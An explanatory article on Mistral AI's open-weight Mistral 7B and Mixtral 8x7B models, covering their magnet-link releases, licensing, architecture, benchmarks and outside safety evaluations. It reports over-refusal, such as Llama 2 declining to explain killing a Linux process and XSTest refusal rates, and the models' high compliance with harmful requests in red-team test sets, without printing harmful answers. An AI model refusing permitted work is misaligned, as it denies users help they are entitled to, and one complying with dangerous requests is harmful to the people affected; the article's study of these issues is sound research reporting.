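# Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, open-weight models released by magnet link

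## Mistral AI, open weights and release by magnet link

Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B are large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The Paris company Mistral AI released them in September and December 2023. Each time, it began by posting a magnet link on X (formerly Twitter) with no explanation. A magnet link identifies a file that people share among themselves over the BitTorrent network, and in each case the file contained the complete model. Anyone could download it, run it on their own machines, alter it and sell the result.

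Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google's DeepMind laboratory, founded Mistral AI in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The company says its first employee started on 5 June and its first funding round took place on 13 June. The round raised €105 million and was, according to Taylor (2023) in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*, the largest seed round (a company's first sale of shares to investors) on record in Europe. The company had no product at the time and expected to launch a model in early 2024. Mensch promised investors and the public "an open-source approach". The first model came out sixteen weeks after the first employee started.

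### What the file contains

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (32,000 in both Mistral models) is to come next given the text so far, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Most of the computation is multiplication by fixed numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets these numbers through training, which means running a great deal of text through the model and adjusting the weights little by little to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can then run the model or train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

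A base model is trained on raw text and continues whatever text a user supplies, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Further training on requests and suitable answers turns it into an instruct model. Each of the two torrents contained a base model, and Mistral AI published an instruct version of each when it later announced the model.

Both models are transformers, each a stack of 32 layers, and each layer has two main parts. The first part, attention, brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query with the earlier tokens' keys and mixes in their values according to how well the keys match the query. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.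 The cache takes up memory on top of the weights and grows with the text. The second part, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Mistral 7B reduces the computation for attention and the size of the cache, while Mixtral has several feed-forward blocks in each layer.

Comparisons between these models and their rivals often use the same few tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school-level maths word problems, HumanEval has short programming tasks, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions. In MT-Bench, a stronger model marks a chat model's answers in short conversations out of ten. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the organisers convert the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

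### How a magnet link works

BitTorrent is a system for distributing large files. People who download the same file at the same time upload parts of it to each other, so the original source can serve very large numbers of downloaders with little extra load (Cohen, 2008, *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*). The system depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a different one.

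*Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) requires a magnet link to contain a 40-character hash and makes everything else optional. Mistral's first link is still on the *mistral-7B-v0.1* page of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It contains a hash beginning 208b101a, a display name for the file and the addresses of two trackers.

1. The user's program looks for peers, other computers that hold the file or are fetching it. It can send the hash to a tracker, a server that keeps a list of them. Without a tracker it turns to a distributed hash table, a directory that the participating computers keep jointly. In the scheme that Loewenstern and Norberg (2008), in *DHT Protocol*, describe, every computer in the directory has a number, and the program contacts computers whose numbers lie closer and closer to the hash until it finds the peers' addresses.
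2. From a peer the program fetches a description of the file and computes its hash. If the result differs from the hash in the link, the description is not the right one.
3. The description contains a separate hash for every piece of the file. The program collects pieces from many peers, usually in random order, and checks each against its hash.
4. As soon as a piece passes, the program announces it to the other peers and can send it on. A downloader becomes a source before the download is complete.

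This chain of hashes prevents the publisher from changing the file behind a link. If Mistral had corrected a single weight, the piece containing it would have had a new hash, which would have changed the description and therefore the hash in the link. The corrected model would have been a separate torrent with its own link, and the old link would still have led to the original model.

The publisher cannot recall the file either. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explained why: as long as one person anywhere keeps sharing the file, anyone with the link can get it. If nobody shares it, the torrent stops working. A publisher loses control of any open-weight model once enough people have copies, however they got them, but with a torrent there is also no single host that a company or a court could order to delete the file. By contrast,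 a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* page, for example, lists the model as retired since 30 March 2025 and directs customers to a newer one, but still links to the weights.

The size of each download follows from the model's parameter count, because both files store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Mistral 7B has 7.24 billion parameters (the company rounds this up to 7.3), which take up 14.5 GB. The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) gave 13.4 GB for the same torrent, because many programs count in binary gigabytes of 1,073,741,824 bytes. Mixtral's 46.7 billion parameters take up 93.4 GB, or 87 binary gigabytes, which matches the "87GB torrent" that the developer Simon Willison described in *Mixtral of experts* (2023).

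### Apache 2.0 and the Llama 2 licence

The right to use a model's weights comes from their licence, and here too Mistral gave up more control than its main rival. It released both models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute the work, free of charge and for any purpose, and the copyright holder cannot revoke that permission. Anyone who redistributes the work must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. They need not publish their changes, so a firm can build a closed product on an Apache model. The work comes without any warranty. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) says the model "can be used without restrictions", which is correct for use, but the notice requirements still apply to redistribution.

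The obvious comparison in 2023 was Llama 2, the family of models that Meta had released that July. Meta also let people download the weights and use them commercially for free, but they first had to give Meta their contact details and accept its terms. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at will. That threshold affected only a few of the largest technology companies, and Fortune (2023) remarked that the clause seemed odd given Meta's talk of open source. The licence also barred anyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve a rival language model. A use policy prohibited many other uses, including military work, weapons development, malware, disinformation and practising law or medicine without a licence. If a user broke any of these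 terms, Meta could end the agreement, and the user then had to delete the model.

It is doubtful that Meta's use policy achieved much in practice, since a company can hardly monitor what people do with a file on their own computers. But the policy gave Meta grounds to act against a known offender. Mistral has no such grounds with Mistral 7B, because the model's licence does not prohibit using it to write malware, even where that is illegal.

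### What the company withheld

Mistral did not publish the models' training data or training code. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) set out the model's design and provided code for running it, but did not say what data the base model was trained on. For the instruct version, it mentioned public datasets from Hugging Face without naming any. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) described the later model's training data only as "data extracted from the open Web". *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) added only that the share of multilingual text had increased considerably. Willison (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, called the lack of information about training data "unsurprising but disappointing".

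This limits what outsiders can do with the files. They can run the model, examine its weights and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. They also cannot check whether the training text included copyrighted books, personal details or questions from the tests on which the company reported its scores.

Much of the press nevertheless called the models open source, a software term meaning that the public gets the source code from which a program is built. On the day Mistral announced Mixtral, an anonymous commenter under Slashdot's *Mistral Says Mixtral, Its New Open Source LLM, Matches or Outperforms* (2023) objected that a model without public code or training data "is not even open source". Another asked whether the published weights counted for nothing. The weights are valuable, given what the licence allows, but the first commenter was right about the term. "Open-weight"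 is more exact, and Mistral itself wrote of "open weights" when it announced Mixtral.

### The two releases

Each model came out in three stages: a bare link, an announcement on the company's website and a technical paper.

| | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet link | 27 September 2023, 03:44 UTC | 8 December 2023, 15:44 UTC |
| Announcement | 27 September 2023 | 11 December 2023 |
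| Paper | 10 October 2023 | 8 January 2024 |
| Download | 14.5 GB | 93.4 GB |

Accounts of both releases differ by a day or so on when the link was posted. The dates can be checked because the identification number of a Twitter post encodes the time of posting. A copy of Mistral 7B on Hugging Face preserves the address of the September post, whose number corresponds to 03:44 UTC on 27 September. That was early morning in Paris but still the evening of Tuesday 26 September in the United States, which is why 404 Media, an American outlet, wrote "Tuesday". Weights & Biases' *Mistral Quietly Unveils Mixtral 8x7B* includes the address of the December post, whose number corresponds to 15:44 UTC on Friday 8 December, when it was already 9 December in Japan but still Friday in Europe and America. Gizmodo's *Buzzy Startup Just Dumps AI Model That Beats GPT-3.5* put the post "over the weekend", which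 is slightly too late.

After each magnet link appeared, developers had the weights but little other information until the announcement. Whoever wrote the Hugging Face page for the first torrent listed the model's basic settings, repeated a rumour that it had been trained on up to eight trillion tokens, guessed that the code for Llama 2 might run it, and proposed to "figure this out together". Mixtral's announcement came three days after its link. In that time, a Reddit user worked out that the model had eight "experts", or parallel feed-forward blocks, and used two of them for each token. The user called it a scaled-down GPT-4, based on leaks about OpenAI's best model at the time. The announcement confirmed the number of experts and how many the model used per token.

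Many developers loved the magnet-link releases. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who writes a weekly newsletter, found the first one stylish and headed his item about it "Libertarian Cyberpunk with French characteristics" (Clark, 2023, *Import AI 342*). Mistral posted the December link in the same week that Google launched Gemini, its new family of models. Google promoted Gemini with polished videos, and critics accused it of editing and staging one of them to make the model look more capable. VentureBeat (2023) compared the two launches and quoted Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, on "an over-rehearsed professional release video talking about a revolution in AI". Gizmodo quoted a commentator who described Mistral's release as "No blog, no sizzle, no description" and thought that the company had understood its audience of engineers.

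Posting a bare link was also a form of publicity. Jay Scambler, an advocate of open-source AI, told VentureBeat that the buzz was probably the point, and Willison called the link "a neat marketing trick". The September announcement supports them. Mistral AI thanked the teams of Hugging Face and of the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft for helping to make the model run everywhere, so the company had prepared the ordinary channels of distribution before or while it posted the torrent. Mistral continued the practice in April 2024, when it posted a third link, to a 281 GB model named Mixtral 8x22B. *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b* (Willison, 2024) describes the raw torrent link as the company's "standard operating procedure".

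Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, complained to 404 Media within days of the first release that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all.

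## The design, scores and missing moderation of Mistral 7B

Mistral AI built Mistral 7B, its first model, to perform like a larger model while running on modest hardware. The design closely follows Meta's Llama models, apart from two main changes to attention.

### Grouped-query attention

Each layer of Mistral 7B runs attention 32 times in parallel, and each run, called a head, has its own queries. In the original transformer, every head also has its own keys and values, and the program has to keep all of them in the key-value cache. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache far smaller but can reduce quality. *GQA* (2023) proposed a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. Mistral 7B has 8 key-value heads, each shared by four of its 32 query heads.

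The saving is easy to work out from the dimensions that Mistral AI published. A key is a list of 128 numbers, and so is a value. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up:

2 (key and value) × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 32 layers = 131,072 bytes

A text of 32,768 tokens therefore needs 4 binary gigabytes (GiB) of cache. With 32 key-value heads it would need 16 GiB, which is more than the model's weights take up. The difference matters most when one machine serves many users, because each conversation needs its own cache.

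### The sliding window and the rolling cache

In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Mistral 7B uses sliding window attention, which limits each layer to the previous 4,096 tokens. For a text of 16,384 tokens, this cuts the comparisons in each head from about 134 million to 59 million. Mistral AI reported that the model ran twice as fast at that length after outside developers adapted two software libraries to the window.

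Text outside the 4,096-token window can still influence the output indirectly. When the second layer reads a token from 4,096 positions back, that token already contains information that the first layer mixed in from up to 4,096 positions further back. Each layer extends the reach by another window, so 32 layers can in theory reach about 131,000 tokens.

The window also allows a rolling cache, which stops growing once it holds 4,096 tokens. No layer uses keys and values from outside the window, so the program can overwrite them. It stores the keys and values for position *i* in slot *i* mod 4,096, the remainder when *i* is divided by 4,096. For example, those for position 5,000 go into slot 904 and replace those for position 904.

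| Design | Tokens in the cache | Cache for a text of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 key-value heads, no window | 32,768 | 16 GiB |
| 8 key-value heads, no window | 32,768 | 4 GiB |
| 8 key-value heads, window of 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.5 GiB |

At the paper's listed context length of 8,192 tokens, the sliding window only halves the cache, from 1 GiB to 0.5 GiB. Mistral AI wrote that the rolling cache does not affect quality but published no measurements to support this.

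The 131,000-token figure is an upper limit, and the useful reach is probably much shorter. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) pointed out that information from far back must pass through several layers, which is hard for a model to learn. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested this on five models, including the instruct version of Mistral 7B. They limited the cache to 512 tokens, placed a secret code in a text, added filler and checked which of four possible codes the model rated most likely. Just after the code had left the cache, Mistral 7B was right in 97 of 100 trials. In the hardest setting, the text first explained how to recognise the code, the code followed at least 512 tokens later, and both had left the cache by the end. Mistral 7B was then right 39.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The theoretical reach with a 512-token window is about 16,000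 tokens, yet the explanation in these trials was less than 2,000 tokens from the end. The model's normal window is eight times larger, so the exact distances may be different in normal use.

Sliding windows have another weakness. According to *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), language models give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are, and performance collapses when the window moves past them. The usual remedy is to keep the first four tokens in the cache permanently. Mistral's rolling cache overwrites them like any others, although a model trained with a sliding window may depend on them less.

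Mistral AI soon dropped the sliding window. The *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists a context of 32,000 tokens, up from 8,000, and "No Sliding-Window Attention". The card gives no reason. At full length, the newer version needs the 4 GiB cache again. The technique has survived in models that combine it with full attention. According to DeLise and Cromelin, Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one layer with full attention.

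### Scores against Llama 2

The announcement's first performance claim was that Mistral 7B "Outperforms Llama 2 13B on all benchmarks", although the Llama model has nearly twice as many parameters. Mistral AI tested both models itself instead of quoting Meta's results. Further down the page, though, it called the two models "on par" on knowledge. In the October paper, Mistral 7B scored 69.9% on TriviaQA and Llama 2 13B scored 69.6%. The Mixtral paper, published three months later, gave a new set of results in which several of Mistral 7B's scores had changed.

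| Test | Mistral 7B, first paper | Mistral 7B, Mixtral paper | Llama 2 13B, Mixtral paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.1% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| TriviaQA | 69.9% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K | 52.2% | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| HumanEval | 30.5% | 26.2% | 18.9% |

The later figures contradict the claim that Mistral 7B wins on every benchmark. It beats Llama 2 13B on eleven of the twelve tests in the same table, but trails it by 1.5 points on TriviaQA. Llama 2 13B's TriviaQA score had also fallen, from 69.6% to 64.0%, so Mistral AI had probably changed how it ran or marked that test. It described the procedure in the same terms as before and did not mention a change.

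The broader claim that a small model could match or beat one nearly twice its size is much better supported. Even in the later table, the lead in mathematics is about 16 points. For GSM8K, the company generated eight answers to each problem and took the most common one, so a user who asks once should expect a lower score. Mistral AI estimated that the model performed like a Llama 2 more than three times its size on reasoning, comprehension and MMLU, but like one only 1.9 times its size on knowledge. It attributed the difference to models with fewer parameters being able to store fewer facts, which fits the TriviaQA result.

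The instruct version did about as well as chat models with 13 billion parameters. It scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, slightly above Llama 2 13B Chat at 6.65 but below WizardLM 13B at 7.2. Visitors to a website for comparing anonymous answers preferred Mistral's 5,020 times and Llama 2 13B's 4,143 times. The company called this version "a simple and preliminary demonstration" that others could easily train the base model further.

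### Röttger's complaint and the company's answer

Paul Röttger had compiled a list of 178 questions with Mistral 7B's answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. Together, these showed that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing, ways to restore racial segregation, methods of suicide and of killing a spouse, and how to make an illegal drug. Its refusals were inconsistent. For example, it answered a question about attacking a woman in the street but refused one about beating a wife and recommended a therapist.

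Röttger's main objection, however, was to Mistral's silence about safety. He wrote to 404 Media that the company had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to publish them, and that if it had meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly "from the get go". He thought a well-funded company had a duty to be open about safety, particularly when it presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a central aim.

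Archived copies of the release page show that Mistral added a note after Röttger had posted examples of the answers. The note said that the instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *XSTest* that they had sent Mistral examples of unsafe answers shortly before the note appeared. They describe it as saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated, but its wording leaves open whether the company had decided against moderation or had not yet added it.

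On the day of the release, Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) made a general case for openness, calling community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". A company that offers a model only through its own servers controls the model's output, whereas developers who have the weights can set the guardrails and editorial tone themselves. Public institutions and private companies could also audit open models for flaws and detect misuse.

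The argument about control is the stronger of the two, and tests of other models built on Mistral 7B support it. Hugging Face trained two chat models from it, Zephyr-α and Zephyr-β. In *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave 100 dangerous requests to both models and to Mistral's own instruct version. Zephyr-α answered 9% of them unsafely, Zephyr-β 36% and Mistral's version 49%. Developers could therefore make the model much safer than Mistral had, but nothing obliged them to, and the gap between the two Zephyrs shows how much safety depended on the details of training.

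Auditing is a weaker argument for open weights. Röttger found his examples by asking questions, which also works with closed models, and *XSTest* covers GPT-4 too. Open weights do let researchers study a model's internals, and some did so with Mistral 7B. But an audit cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody can recall them. Auditors may also be unable to find the cause of a flaw without the training data. Röttger and colleagues suspected that unbalanced training data explained some wrongful refusals by the Llama and Mistral models, but could not examine that data.

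### The guardrail prompt

The October paper offered a more practical answer, a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that an application's developer places before the user's text. Mistral AI's version tells the model to be helpful, respectful and truthful and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. The company reported that with this prompt the instruct model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in its test. The prompt also made the model slightly less useful, lowering its MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.58, while Llama 2's longer safety prompt lowered it to 6.38.

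The paper does not report how many of the 175 prompts the model declined without the system prompt, so the test cannot show how much the system prompt helped. More importantly, anyone who runs the weights can leave the system prompt out. It helps an honest developer whose customers might ask for dangerous things, but it does not stop someone who downloads the model to get such answers.

The paper also warned against over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. When asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, Mistral 7B with its system prompt gave the correct command. Llama 2 13B with Meta's prompt declined, on the ground that it was unethical to harm or terminate processes. The example is a little unfair to Llama 2, since both models answered correctly without system prompts. Meta later stopped recommending its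 original prompt, after criticism from Röttger's group and others.

As a further safeguard, the company suggested using Mistral 7B itself to classify requests or answers as acceptable or not. On the company's own dataset, 99.4% of the items that the model passed as acceptable were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of all acceptable items. But when Vidgen and colleagues used Mistral's moderation prompt to judge 3,000 answers from 15 models, only 45% of the judgments were correct, mainly because most of the safe answers were flagged as unsafe.

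### Independent tests of the model

Three studies by researchers outside the company measured what the paper had left out. Röttger, the company's critic, co-wrote the first two, so only the third is independent of both Röttger and the company.

*SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests, 20 each on suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. Three trained annotators labelled every answer, and a majority vote settled disagreements. *XSTest* has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as how to kill time at an airport. Its authors labelled the answers by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

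Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions written by GPT-3.5. They slightly reworded Mistral's prompt and sampled 20 answers to each question. They used a safety classifier to assess answers to the harmful questions and searched for phrases such as "I cannot" to find refusals of the harmless ones. Their totals imply that they counted a harmful question against the model if even one of its 20 answers complied.

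| Test of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Result | No system prompt | Mistral's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues, 100 unsafe requests | Unsafe answer | 49% | 10% |
| Röttger and colleagues, 200 unsafe questions | Full compliance | 64% | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 100 harmful questions | Compliance in 20 tries | 65% | 31% |
| Röttger and colleagues, 250 safe questions | Full or partial refusal | 1.6% | 18.8% |
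| Zheng and colleagues, 100 harmless questions | Refusal in 20 tries | 0% | 0% |

(In one sentence, Vidgen and colleagues give 46% instead of the 49% in their table.)

Without the system prompt, the model complied with roughly half to two thirds of dangerous requests. On *SimpleSafetyTests* it gave unsafe answers to 65% of the requests about fraud, its worst category, and to 35% of those about child abuse. Llama 2 13B gave no unsafe answers on the same test, with or without the prompt. Röttger's complaint was therefore well founded, and the failures in his 178 examples were not rare.

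The prompt made a large difference, but no outside test reproduced the company's perfect score. Zheng and colleagues used the prompt and asked the model 100 harmful questions 20 times each. The model complied in only 109 of its 2,000 answers, about one in twenty, but it complied at least once on 31 of the 100 questions, so a single try can be misleading. The prompt was less effective on two older sets of harmful requests. Compliance fell from 77% to 45% on one, and only from 86% to 72% on the other, which consists of direct commands.

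The same study examined the model's internal states, which required access to its weights. Harmful and harmless questions produced clearly different states even without a system prompt. Adding a system prompt did not separate them noticeably further, but it shifted both in a direction that made refusal more likely. So the model already largely distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones, but its training had not linked that distinction to refusing.

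The shift also helps to explain why the model refused more safe questions with the prompt. In *XSTest*, these refusals rose from 4 of 250 to 47, counting partial ones. With the prompt, for example, the model refused to explain how to blow up a fake hospital for a film. Zheng and colleagues found no such refusals with Mistral's prompt, but their set was easier because they had removed any harmless question that GPT-3.5 refused. Llama 2 70B did much worse than Mistral 7B, fully or partly refusing 59.6% of the safe questions in *XSTest* with its original system prompt and 29.6% without it. GPT-4 had the best balance, fully or partly refusing 8.4% of safe questions and fully complying with only one unsafe question.

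Measuring over-refusal is still standard, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) used *XSTest* to do it. System prompts are still an unreliable remedy. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety prompt made three newer models safer, but its effect on harmless requests varied by model. Better training can ease the trade-off. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between compliance and refusal. GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer and more helpful than its predecessor o3.

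Version 0.2 of the instruct model was considerably more cautious. Without a system prompt, it complied at least once with 27% of the harmful questions from Zheng and colleagues, down from 65%, and with Mistral's prompt, it did so with 5%. It refused none of the harmless questions, with or without the prompt. Yet its model card still includes the sentence about having no moderation mechanisms. Mistral's models also kept their reputation for compliance. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 50 models on 440 potentially unsafe requests and singled out Mistral's for fulfilling them at significantly higher rates.

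## The design, scores and later use of Mixtral 8x7B

Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model that differs from Mistral 7B mainly in having eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer instead of one. Each token passes through only two of the eight. Mixtral also drops Mistral 7B's sliding window, so attention in every layer can cover the full context of 32,768 tokens.

### One token through a layer

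A token reaches the experts as a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*. Each layer has a router, a small table of weights, *W*, with one column per expert.

1. The router multiplies *x* by *W*, which gives eight scores.
2. It keeps the two highest scores and sets the other six to minus infinity.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The six discarded experts get a weight of zero, so the program does not run them.
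4. The two remaining experts process *x*, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to the weights.

In symbols, with *Eᵢ* for expert *i*, the output is:

y = Σ Softmax(Top2(x · W))ᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

Suppose the eight scores are 0.3, 2.0, −1.1, 0.8, 1.0, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The router keeps experts 2 and 5, which have the highest scores. Since *e*² is 7.39 and *e*¹ is 2.72, their weights are 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27, and the output is 0.73 × E₂(x) + 0.27 × E₅(x). The next layer has its own router and eight experts, and may well use a different pair. Mistral AI trained the routers and experts together, so nobody decided in advance what each expert would do.

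### Why "8x7B" is not 56 billion

The name suggests eight copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. But Mistral multiplied only the feed-forward blocks. An expert consists of three tables of 4,096 × 14,336 weights, so one expert in each of the 32 layers comes to:

3 × 4,096 × 14,336 × 32 = 5.64 billion

The rest of the model is mostly attention, plus the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. It has 1.6 billion parameters, and every token uses all of them.

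| | Calculation (billions) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 × 5.64 + 1.6 | 7.24 billion |
| Mixtral, active for one token | 2 × 5.64 + 1.6 | 12.9 billion |
| Mixtral, total | 8 × 5.64 + 1.6 | 46.7 billion |

The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, and the announcement said that Mixtral runs at the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model. However, the machine normally holds all 93.4 GB of weights in memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. That is less than the 140 GB or so for Llama 2 70B, but far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Mistral AI acknowledged this in its paper, and added that routing and loading several experts on one device cause some extra work. The design is better suited to operators who process many requests together than to a single user at home.

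Users can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) used 4 bits per weight, which reduces Mixtral to about 23 GB, and ran the model on one 40 GB graphics card. Grover tested whether routing makes a model less reliable when the program picks tokens partly at random instead of always taking the most likely one. On 240 short arithmetic problems, Mixtral got about 30% right at every level of randomness, so routing did not seem to add instability.

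### What the experts specialise in

Despite their name, Mixtral's experts showed little sign of specialising by subject. Mistral AI counted which experts the routers in the first, middle and last layers selected for different kinds of text. The selections were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy, and differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated maths problems.

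The routers' choices of expert followed syntax more than subject. For example, they sent the spaces that indent lines of computer code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. Consecutive tokens also tended to share an expert. Random routing would give two consecutive tokens the same first choice 12.5% of the time. The figure was about 14% in the first layer and between 24% and 28% in the middle layer. If the experts are spread over several machines, a run of similar tokens can therefore overload one machine while others sit idle.

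Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, examined whether Mixtral sends harmful prompts to different experts than harmless ones. Of its 256 experts, counting those in each layer separately, 216 received similar shares of tokens from both kinds of prompt. Another 22 received a larger share from the harmless prompts, and 18 from the harmful ones. This was a student project with only ten prompts of each kind, and Siddiky chose the cut-offs between these groups after looking at the data, so the 40 exceptions may be partly due to chance. The study does not support the idea that a few "harmful experts" produce the dangerous answers and that a developer could simply remove them.

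### Mistral AI's scores

The company compared Mixtral with Llama 2 70B, then the leading open-weight model, and with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

| Test | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.6% | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 86.7% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.8% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
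| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.2% | 83.2% | 81.6% |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 60.7% | 49.8% | 52.2% |
| GSM8K | 58.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| MT-Bench, instruct or chat versions | 8.30 | 6.86 | 8.32 |

According to the paper's summary, Mixtral "outperforms or matches" Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on every test. This somewhat overstates the results in the table, and the introduction's wording, "most benchmarks", is accurate. Mixtral came last on WinoGrande, lost to Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag and was slightly behind GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench. In a longer comparison with Llama 2 70B alone, it won nine of twelve tests but also lost on TriviaQA, by 71.5% to 73.0%. General knowledge was a relative weakness, as it was for Mistral 7B.

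The paper also gives two GSM8K scores for Mixtral, 58.4% and 74.4%. The higher score, like Mistral 7B's, comes from taking the most common of eight answers to each question. This method also raised Llama 2 70B's score, to 69.6%.

Mixtral's clearest advantages over Llama 2 70B were in programming and in European languages other than English. It led by less than a point on MMLU in English, but by 5.8 to 7.3 points in French, German, Spanish and Italian.

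On Chatbot Arena, Mixtral's instruct version had a rating of 1121 on 22 December 2023, the highest of any open-weight model. It ranked above Claude 2.1 and the best version of GPT-3.5 (both 1117), Google's Gemini Pro (1111) and Llama 2 70B's chat version (1077), but below three versions of GPT-4 and two older Claude models. Its 4-point lead over Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 was practically a tie, since by the usual Elo formula it corresponds to winning 50.6% of comparisons. The 44-point lead over Llama 2 corresponds to winning 56%, and the 122-point gap behind GPT-4 Turbo to winning about a third.

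### Outside tests

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Mixtral's instruct version and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same questions within two weeks of Mixtral's announcement. Their paper, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023), is mainly about Google's new model and includes Mixtral for comparison.

| Test | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.81 | 67.75 |
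| MMLU, with reasoning written out | 59.57 | 70.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 60.76 | 71.02 |
| GSM8K | 71.65 | 78.01 |
| HumanEval | 45.12 | 74.39 |
| Translation from English into 20 languages | 30.27 | 40.00 |
| WebArena (carrying out tasks on websites) | 1.39 | 8.87 |

The MMLU result supports the company's claim, but Mixtral was behind on everything else in the table, and far behind in programming. This may be partly because the announcement compared Mixtral with the "GPT3.5 base model", whereas Akter and colleagues used the chat model that customers were buying. The company also left HumanEval out of its comparison with GPT-3.5. The translation test put Mixtral at a disadvantage, since French was the only one of the 20 languages that Mistral said the model could handle, but even in French it scored 66.73 against 70.99. Mixtral was cheaper, costing the researchers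 $0.60 per million tokens, while GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens.

A model can also score high because it saw the test problems in training. GSM8K's problems are public, and text scraped from the web may contain them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 similar new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Human solvers found the new problems about as hard as the old ones, so a model that does clearly worse on them has probably adapted to the old test in some way.

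| Base model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.6% | 24.6% | +1.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1% | 55.7% | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | −0.8 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

Each of the two Mistral drops could be chance on its own. But almost every Mistral model in the study did worse on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues named the family as one of those that systematically overfit, meaning that they do better on the familiar test than their ability warrants. With a differently worded prompt, each drop shrank to about one point.

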